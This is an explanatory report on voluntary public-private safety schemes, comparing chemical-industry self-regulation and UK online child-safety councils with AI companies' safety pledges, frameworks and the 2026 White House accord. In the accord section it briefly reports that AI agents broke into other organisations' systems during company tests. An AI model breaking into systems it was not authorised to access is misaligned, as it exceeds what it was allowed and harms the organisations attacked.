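# Public-private partnerships for AI safety and their track record in other digital sectors

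## What public-private safety schemes are and why companies join them

In a public-private safety scheme, companies follow safety practices by agreement with a government, or at its urging, rather than under a law that requires each practice. Governments have long used such schemes to curb industrial pollution, and later extended them to online child safety, extremist content and the security of connected devices. They now also use them for artificial intelligence, mainly for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable available.

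Under self-regulation, an industry writes, monitors and enforces its own rules. Under co-regulation, industry writes or helps write the rules, and a public authority approves, monitors or can replace them. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because industries often start to regulate themselves after officials have hinted at a law. A backstop is the authority's power to impose a binding rule or a penalty if the voluntary scheme fails.

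The schemes come in six main models, and the state brings something different to each.

| Model | What it is | What the state contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge, or voluntary commitment | A public promise by a company to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it | An occasion, publicity and political pressure |
| Joint council | A standing body in which officials and companies, often with civil society, agree on practices | Officials who take part and carry the results into policy |
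| Industry forum | A membership body that competing companies found and fund to share information and practices | Encouragement, and the prospect of law if the forum does little |
| Testing agreement | A company's consent to let a government body evaluate its model, often before public release | Testers, and knowledge of threats that companies may lack |
| Code of practice | A written set of measures that companies sign, with or without legal force | Help with drafting, approval, and sometimes legal weight |
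| Certification | A check by an outside body that a company or product meets a standard | Recognition of the standard, and sometimes a safe harbour (legal protection for companies that follow an approved scheme) |

### Why governments ask instead of ordering

Speed is the most obvious reason governments still use voluntary pledges. A statute can take years, and *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, notes that changing public policy is especially difficult during partisan gridlock. A pledge needs little more than a meeting and a text. One example is the White House accord on AI, which six technology companies signed in September 2026.

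Officials may also know too little about a new technology to write a good rule. When companies understand it far better than the state does, a detailed law can require the wrong practice, and a joint scheme gives officials time to learn. In other cases the government seeks voluntary cooperation because it has no power to compel companies. An agency without a statutory right to inspect a model can test it only if the developer agrees.

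Potoski and Prakash report that some environmental groups complained that the voluntary programmes of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were an excuse for inaction. They cite the climate programmes that George W. Bush's administration set up in place of mandatory rules. They also argue that a scheme's effect matters more than its founders' motives, since a scheme created to prevent a law may become a serious one. That seems right, but it depends heavily on being able to measure the effect.

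### The company's choice, in numbers

Safety practices cost money, but companies may agree to ones that no law requires, partly because a law, if it comes, would apply to every company in the industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the industry as a whole often suffers the consequences when it fails to regulate itself.

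Suppose five firms can each adopt a safety practice at a cost of 10. A law would cost each firm 30, whether or not it had adopted the practice. If fewer than four firms adopt, the law passes with probability 0.6, so its expected cost is 18 per firm. If four or more adopt, the probability falls to 0.2 and the expected cost to 6. Each firm compares its total expected cost with and without the practice, given what the others do.

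| Other firms that adopt | Cost of adopting | Cost of staying out | Cost of adopting with a members-only benefit of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 10 + 18 = 28 | 18 | 17 |
| 3 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 18 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 6 | 5 |

With the last column set aside, a firm gains from adopting only when exactly three others have done so, because its decision as the fourth adopter changes the odds of a law. The four adopters then pay 16 each, while the fifth firm stays out and pays 6. This outcome is stable because no adopter would gain by leaving and the free-rider would not gain by joining.

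The outcome in which nobody joins is also stable, because a lone adopter would pay 28 instead of 18 without changing the odds. Every firm, including the adopters, does better with four adopters than with none, but no firm can bring that about alone. A government that brings several companies together at the same time may therefore achieve something even if it offers them nothing.

Political scientists describe voluntary action under threat of law as action in the "shadow of hierarchy". In the example, the fourth firm adopts the practice only if doing so cuts the probability of a law by more than one third, because the practice costs 10 and the law would cost 30. It has no reason to adopt if a law is certain to come, or certain not to, whatever it does. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, summarise a more general model of this pattern by Dawson and Segerson,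 in which a critical number of firms cut their pollution to keep a scheme credible even though others free-ride.

Free-riding is a familiar problem for trade associations. In a chapter on environmental codes, Nash observes that a firm can enjoy many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining.

One remedy is a benefit that only members receive. The last column shows the costs when that benefit is worth 11. In every row, adopting now costs a firm less than staying out, by 1 even where its choice has no effect on the law, so all five firms join.

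Potoski and Prakash's club theory of voluntary programmes, which draws on the economics of clubs, holds that firms join to get a benefit that outsiders don't. Such a benefit is a club good if outsiders can be excluded from it and one member's use doesn't leave less for the others. In their account the good is usually the scheme's reputation. Customers, investors and regulators would like to reward careful firms but cannot tell which ones are careful, and membership gives them a signal. Members can also get more tangible benefits, such as fewer inspections. Potoski and Prakash cite a study by Innes and Sam of the EPA's 33/50 programme, in which inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms, although the agency had promised participants no favours.

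However, the EPA programmes with the largest regulatory rewards tended to have the fewest members, according to Coglianese and Nash's *Government Clubs*. The paper describes a tension in the EPA's schemes between attracting members and upholding standards. In the terms of the example, a scheme that pays 11 may require practices that cost well over 10.

Suppose a firm pays the fee of 1, collects the benefit of 11 and never adopts the practice. Suppose also that the threat of law stays the same, either because four other firms have adopted the practice or because officials only count signatures. Honest membership costs 10 and sham membership costs 1, so cheating saves 9. The scheme works only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds 9. With a detection rate of 30%, the penalty must be above 30. If the only penalty is expulsion, which takes away the benefit of 11, the scheme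 has to catch at least 82% of cheats.

This calculation changes when outsiders can see which companies are genuine adopters. If one of four genuine adopters cheated, the drop to three would raise its own expected legal cost by 12, more than the 9 it saved. Potoski and Prakash name three "swords" against shirking: external audits, disclosure and sanctions. Audits raise the chance of detection, sanctions raise the penalty, and disclosure lets customers and officials help punish shirkers.

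### Responsible Care, a scheme without sanctions

Some scholars argue that voluntary schemes do not need penalties, because shame before peers, new professional norms and the exchange of good practice can lead members to keep their commitments. The best-studied test of this view is Responsible Care, a US chemical industry programme.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, created the programme in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The association required its members to take part. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels, and each firm assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described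 the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had expelled nobody for not meeting the codes.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared participants with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted the emissions that facilities must report to the EPA by the toxicity of 246 chemicals, then measured how far each facility's weighted emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and line of business.

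Large and well-known firms joined more often, as one would expect of companies with a reputation to protect, and so did firms that polluted more than their peers. After 1990, participants improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-participants. The difference was statistically significant in the basic model, but not once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That stricter test had little statistical power because it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Read cautiously, as King and Lenox do, the study found no sign of a benefit and only weak evidence of harm.

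Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that the basic model did not correct for which firms chose to join, and that the stricter one relied on noisy production data. Their own study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a firm's plant in New Jersey might push the whole company into the programme without changing anything at its plant in Louisiana. Using this method, they estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. An earlier draft, with fewer plants, had found no average reduction, and increases of 7–9% in air pollution intensity in some versions of the model. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but none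 of these average estimates indicates that the programme reduced pollution.

The results for accidents were different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. A second method, which matched participating plants with similar non-participating ones, put the figure at only 0.66. The paper valued even this smaller reduction at about $180 million a year.

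The same codes may have worked for accidents but failed for pollution because accidents are public. A gradual change in emissions shows up only when someone analyses the data. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed the others, that this harm grew after a major industry crisis, and that it shrank once the self-regulatory body existed. Firms therefore had a shared interest in preventing one another's accidents. The finding also means that a scheme can protect an industry's reputation whether or not it makes anyone safer.

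A lack of checking does not seem to have been the whole problem. The association made third-party certification mandatory from 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities. One possible explanation, based on the arithmetic above, is that a better chance of detection deters nobody unless a penalty follows. Another is that the original codes prescribed management practices, so an auditor could pass a plant whose pollution had not fallen.

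These results fit poorly with part of King's later view. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third-party checks. The US nuclear industry is a good example of the first point. King and Lenox report that its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice revealed its assessments to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Audits also have a better record elsewhere. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires an outside audit for certification. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* found that joining it improved legal compliance among about 3,700 US facilities.

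### Uptake, implementation and outcome

A scheme's "success" can mean its uptake, implementation or outcome. Uptake is the share of relevant companies that join, implementation is the share of promised measures that members carry out, and outcome is the change in harm or safety that the scheme caused. A scheme can do well on one and badly on another, and for each, the raw figure has to be compared with what companies would have done anyway.

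Responsible Care began with 130 of roughly 1,500 chemical firms, under 9%, but its participants owned about a third of the facilities, so measured uptake depends heavily on whether one counts firms or facilities. Many of a scheme's signatories may also have already followed the practice it requires. Potoski and Prakash expect this of credible schemes, which tend to attract firms that already went beyond the law. Such a scheme helps customers find careful firms without having made those firms more careful.

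Implementation raises the same problem, because members may carry out a promised measure for reasons unrelated to the scheme. During the years of Responsible Care, the Clean Air Act required many chemical plants to install equipment against hazardous air pollutants. A participant could truthfully have reported this work as progress under the pollution code, even though the programme had not caused it.

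The change in outcomes after a scheme begins can be very different from the scheme's effect. Toxicity-weighted emissions in the chemical industry fell by nearly half over the period that King and Lenox studied. But participants in Responsible Care improved after 1990 at about the same pace as before, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. Comparing only the participants before and after 1989 might have made the scheme look like a great success.

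Comparing members with non-members can also understate a scheme's effect, because non-members may improve too if the scheme teaches them better methods or draws critics' attention to them. King and Lenox offered this as one interpretation of their result.

The effect of a self-regulatory programme is hard to isolate when almost every firm in an industry joins at the same time, because there are too few non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study Responsible Care partly to avoid this problem, which tends to arise in more concentrated industries. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI models, so a pledge that all of them sign on the same day creates the same difficulty.

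## Company pledges to governments on AI safety

### The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to Washington to make a joint pledge on AI safety. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight promises that all seven accepted. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

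The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the pledge "an important bridge to government action", and officials did not present it as a substitute for law. An executive order on AI followed that October, and the White House later described it as building on the companies' promises. The government has since rescinded the order but did not undo the pledges.

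Read literally, the promises covered few systems. The July text applied to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a July signatory that never built such a model had promised nothing about the models it sold. The September text instead applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The White House set up no monitoring and did not define what evidence would show that a company had kept a promise.

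Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to monitor compliance from outside. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

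| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release, inside and outside the company, by trying to make them misbehave ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities | 2 | 34% |
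| Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | 7 | 64% |
| Prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%.

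The security of model weights has two averages because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. The text includes Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but the table of scores shows it with full marks. Model weight security has the lowest average of the eight either way.

The 92% score for recognising AI-generated content is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other promise. They had an advantage because an industry coalition had already written a technical standard for labelling content, and six of the eight sat on its steering committee. No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government,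 through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for non-members. The two comparisons are nearly the same because the July signatories were the Forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September average, so signing early may have mattered less than what the Forum's members have in common, possibly their line of business. Some of the other signatories largely do not develop models, so a promise to guard model weights is barely relevant to them.

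A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company kept a promise, so a low score does not show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well without disclosing how, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed something on every security indicator.

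The scores can also be too generous. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, whether or not they shared anything about risks there. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

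Even a perfect score would not show that the pledge had changed a company's behaviour, because the study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for instance, but they have a commercial reason to do that anyway. The researchers suspect that the July signatories' business practices simply fitted the promises better.

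After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported on an attempt to ask all 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. Only a handful commented publicly. Inflection said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Silence is weak evidence, but it suggests that few companies felt a need to reassure the public.

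Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges set precise goals, fit each company's role in the industry and require a public report, perhaps six months after signing. The next large pledge already met part of this standard by requiring each company to publish a document by a set date.

### The Seoul commitments and the published frameworks

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. The companies aimed to improve risk management, accountability and transparency, and specifically promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

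A safety framework is a company's explanation of how it will test its models for severe risks, how much risk it would consider intolerable and what it will do as a model approaches that threshold. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, which each company was free to choose for itself.

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows which companies had published a framework by roughly the time of the deadline. It covers 20 companies because more had joined after the summit; the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update with extra signatories on 7 February 2025. Eleven of the 20 had published a framework. Seven had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had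 only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices.

Ten of the original 16 signatories had therefore published frameworks, although xAI's was a draft. Not all ten can be credited to the pledge, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the summit. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 all published theirs in the first half of February 2025, as the deadline arrived. That timing strongly suggests the pledge had some effect, and it is better evidence of one than anything available for the 2023 commitments.

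The pledges led companies to produce safety frameworks, but the quality of those frameworks is a separate question. METR states that inclusion on its list is not an endorsement, and it points readers to an article by the Federation of American Scientists that criticises the frameworks for vague risk thresholds and insufficiently cautious safeguards.

The most detailed grading is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues. They marked the frameworks that 12 companies had published by then against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Even if few young industries would do well by the standards of much older ones, they calculated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already in other companies' frameworks. One of the most common gaps was the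 failure to say what capabilities would lead a company to pause development.

Anthropic had gone further than most companies by pledging in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

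Like the lone adopter in the earlier numerical example, a company that pauses alone bears the full burden, and the public may be no safer if its rivals carry on. Anthropic came second in the scoring of the 2023 commitments, so its reversal suggests that even at a company that takes its promises fairly seriously, a promise is fragile when the burden of keeping it depends on what competitors do. Anthropic faced no penalty because the Seoul commitments contain none.

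State law has since made part of the Seoul promise mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a broader set of such state laws, including one in Illinois that requires safety audits.

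SB 53 still leaves most of a framework's content to the company. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore face a penalty for ignoring its own promise to pause, but not for openly deleting that promise.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The federal government returned to voluntary pledges on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration now calls AI "super intelligence". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

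The accord's text came largely from the industry. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated a draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the first wave of pledges in 2023.

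The accord is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the wording:

1. "Robust internal controls" monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also prevent models from hacking into other systems.
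2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

On paper, the accord improves on the 2023 commitments, which included outside testing of models but no one to check whether companies kept their promises. However, Stan observes that it has no penalties or timeline, and Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

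In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord but asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and what would happen if a new frontier developer chose not to sign. Cato also worries that officials could punish a developer with little justification, because the accord puts no limits on the government's role. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against a signatory that broke its public promises. That would give the accord a means of enforcement that its text lacks, but no case has tested the idea.

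The most specific criticism of the audits comes from Avani Desai (2026), who argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, which customers might mistake for a judgement on the whole system. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from the stricter standards she proposes, but her description of the gap is accurate, as the wording of the third layer shows.

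Cato, by contrast, sees the companies' freedom to choose an auditor as a strength because it avoids government licensing. The record of Responsible Care gives some support to Desai's worry, since compulsory outside certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

Under the accord, the companies will write their own safety standards at regular meetings. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between AI companies to slow development.

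On 4 October Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

Members of the force met the six companies on 3 December and supplied some of the missing dates. According to CNA, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same date, they are to announce a process for introducing the internal controls. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

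These milestones are easy to verify, which makes them an improvement on the accord itself. But most of them require a company to set up a team, sign a contract or hold a meeting, so it could meet every one without making a model safer. The order is also odd, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the same meeting, adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and that they stressed the need for audit standards, a point on which, at least, they seem to agree with Desai.

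### Reports in place of promises

The G7 group of large democracies has tried a different approach, in which companies describe what they do and a public body publishes their answers. In 2023 its Hiroshima AI Process produced a code of conduct with 11 commitments for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body for economic policy, designed a set of questions about how organisations put the code into practice. Companies did not sign the code, unlike the White House pledge.

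CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* describes a pilot of the reporting system with 20 organisations in 10 countries. The full version opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Filing is voluntary, and the OECD publishes each response in full under the organisation's name.

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that had committed to take part when the framework launched. Seven were Japanese, including Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank, and six were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Japan led the G7 when the process began, which may explain why so many were Japanese. Meta and xAI were not on the list. According to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, 19 organisations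 took part in the first round of reports, published in April 2025. They included advisory firms and research and educational institutions as well as developers.

The OECD's analysis of the filings found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing more sophisticated evaluation methods, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says that participants also reported benefits inside their own organisations. In an assessment for the Brookings Institution, Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded that the documentation work had value for companies internally and externally.

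All of this information comes from what the organisations chose to write about themselves. The OECD says that being on its list is neither an endorsement nor a certification, and that filing a report does not amount to compliance with any other framework. Companies with weak practices can also decline to file without penalty, so the published reports probably make the industry look more careful than it is.

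Wang and colleagues had to search hundreds of scattered documents for evidence and often found none. The Hiroshima reports make that search easier because organisations answer a common set of questions in one place. The OECD launched a revised framework in June 2026 and invites organisations to update their reports every year. It will use reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next review. If the same companies keep filing, outsiders will be able to compare each company's answers from year to year and notice when a practice disappears.

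## Joint councils for child safety online and for AI

A joint council keeps companies and officials meeting, which a pledge does not require. Britain has the longest record with such councils in online safety, although it later used law to pursue much of what they had tried to achieve by agreement.

### Britain's council for child internet safety

In March 2008 the psychologist Tanya Byron, whom the government had asked to review the risks children face online, recommended a national council to address them. Ministers accepted the idea in the UK government's *The Byron Review Action Plan* (2008), and the prime minister launched the UK Council for Child Internet Safety (UKCCIS) on 29 September. More than 100 organisations joined at the start, and membership later passed 160. Members included internet and video game companies, children's charities, regulators and government departments.

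Ministers from the education department and the Home Office chaired the executive board together. A parliamentary committee agreed that a minister should chair the board, because this would give members direct access to policy-making. But it questioned the exclusion of the culture department, according to the UK government's reply. By 2018 all three departments shared the chair. The UK government's *Board announced for new UK Council for Internet Safety* lists Twitter, the trade body TechUK, the children's charity NSPCC and the communications regulator Ofcom among the other board members.

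The board met every quarter and worked by discussion. At its December 2017 meeting, the digital minister, Matt Hancock, presented a plan to extend the council's work from children to all internet users and to drop "Child" from its name. According to the minutes (UKCCIS, 2017), members were broadly happy with the changes, though some feared that child protection would get less attention. The government had already published the plan, so members were mostly commenting on a decision ministers had made. The UK Council for Internet Safety replaced UKCCIS in 2018.

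The council had no statutory powers, so it could not fine companies, inspect their systems or demand their data, and companies could ignore its advice. UKCCIS's *UK Council for Child Internet Safety*, a summary of the board's role, lists self-regulation among both the board's activities and its values.

The council mostly produced advice. It published Britain's first child internet safety strategy in December 2009 and guidance for companies on chat, search, moderation and social networking in 2010. It later published guides for parents and for start-up social media companies. Byron congratulated the council on the strategy in her progress review, *Do we have safer children in a digital world*. She surveyed 148 members for the review, and 72 replied. However, she had proposed the council herself, and she chose not to audit progress on each of her recommendations because she had allowed five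 years for them. The review is therefore better evidence of the council's activity than of any change in companies' behaviour.

### Home internet filters

The clearest test of the British approach was a promise that Ofcom could measure. In July 2013 the government announced an agreement with BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, the four largest providers of fixed-line internet. Each promised to offer new customers a family-friendly filter by the end of that year, according to SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* (2014). The filter works on the provider's network, so one setting covers every device on the home connection. The government later counted an "unavoidable choice" about filters among the council's achievements, although it had made the agreement with the four companies directly.

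Under "active choice", a provider asks customers to choose whether to have the filter. Under a default-on setting, the filter is on unless the customer turns it off. The table compares the take-up Ofcom found in 2014, as The Drum (2014) reported it, with the following year's figures from the BBC's *Porn filters not widely used in UK says Ofcom*.

| Provider | Take-up in 2014 | Take-up in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
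| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12% |
| BT | 5% | 6% |

Sky had the highest take-up in 2015 because, as the BBC explains, it switched the filter on even for customers who ignored the question. The other three providers relied on customers to choose. If 6% to 14% of Sky's customers would have chosen a filter themselves, as at the other companies, the default added 16 to 34 percentage points to take-up.

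That range is only a rough guide, since Sky's customers may have differed from BT's. Comparing the two years is harder still. ISPreview, a British broadband news site, points out that the 2014 figures covered new customers who had been offered a filter, at a time when three of the providers had barely begun. The change in which customers were counted probably explains much of TalkTalk's apparent fall, but it is hard to see how it could explain Sky's rise so far above the rest.

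Many customers had no children at home, so low take-up did not necessarily mean that families had rejected the filters. If 30% of each provider's customers had children at home, BT's 6% take-up could represent up to a fifth of its families, and Sky's 40% would have to include some childless homes. In 2017 Ofcom found that 39% of parents of children aged 3–4 and 37% of parents of children aged 5–15 used network filters, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Reveals UK Attitudes Toward Network Level Filtering by ISPs* (2017). None of these figures measures how much the filters reduced the harmful material children saw.

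All four companies had promised only to offer a filter, so they could keep their promise while very few homes used one. Switching filters on by default would have required little more technical work and reached many more homes. It would also have imposed filtering on adults who had not asked for it, which is the main argument for active choice.

Ofcom's measurements also showed that Virgin Media had not fully carried out the agreement. ITPro's *Just one in seven households use porn filters* reports that the company asked only 35% of its new customers in 2014 whether they wanted filters. The engineers who set up broadband for most new customers often skipped the question. The company's chief executive admitted that it had fallen short of its commitments, and the company said it was fixing the problem. The AI pledges of 2023 had no equivalent of Ofcom, whose reports could embarrass a company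 even though the filter agreement carried no penalty.

### From the council to the Online Safety Act

The providers were four established British companies with a simple task. Social media platforms were harder to bring into talks. In May 2018 Hancock, by then culture secretary, said that only four of the 14 companies he had invited to talks had turned up, and that this had encouraged him to legislate.

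The government's Online Harms White Paper of April 2019 concluded that existing regulation and voluntary initiatives had not gone far or fast enough, and that companies' efforts were too inconsistent to keep users safe. A council could spread good practice among companies that wanted to improve, but it could not force a company that did little to do more. The White Paper proposed a legal duty of care towards users and an independent regulator to enforce it.

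The Online Safety Act followed in 2023 and gave the job to Ofcom. Online services must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal material and take proportionate measures against it. Ofcom writes codes of practice, and a company that follows the relevant code counts as complying, though it may choose other measures that are equally effective. Ofcom can demand information and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Companies still help shape the codes through consultation, but they can no longer opt out of the safety requirements.

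The first duties took effect in 2025, and Ofcom immediately opened an enforcement programme on file-sharing services, which offenders use to distribute child abuse imagery. Some services responded by introducing hash matching, which automatically recognises known images, and others blocked visitors from Britain. Ofcom is reporting its own success and gives no count, but the timing is persuasive evidence that enforcement prompted these changes. Small file-sharing sites have little reputation to protect and would gain little from a seat on a council, so voluntary schemes tend to miss them.

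Despite the Act, Ofcom said in November 2026 that it was still not satisfied with the industry's efforts. It announced stricter rules, which would apply from February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Services that host users' content would have to ban adults they find sharing abuse imagery. Large platforms would also have to look for previously unknown imagery, but only in what users share publicly (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Ofcom said it had no power to make companies scan people's devices.

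Ministers are again bargaining over that gap. In September 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, announced a law requiring protections for children on the devices themselves. According to Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026), the government will reconsider if companies introduce their own safeguards first, but Nandy called legislation "almost certain". As in the earlier numerical example, companies have little reason to act first when a threat looks certain to be carried out.

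### The Internet Watch Foundation

Another British scheme has run since 1996 and has a much better reputation. That August the Metropolitan Police wrote to internet providers about newsgroups it believed contained illegal material, and warned that it might turn to enforcement if they did not cooperate. The industry, the police and the government negotiated an agreement on "rating, reporting and responsibility", which created an independent body to take complaints from the public. That body became the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). Fees from member companies pay for most of its work.

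Someone who finds a suspected image of child sexual abuse online can report it to the IWF's hotline. An analyst decides whether the image is illegal under British law and traces the server that hosts it. If the server is in Britain, the IWF works with the police and sends the hosting company a takedown notice. If the server is abroad, the IWF passes the report to a partner hotline or the police in that country. Removal abroad can take longer, so since 2004 the IWF has also kept a list of individual page addresses. Internet providers and other members use the list to block access while the material remains online.

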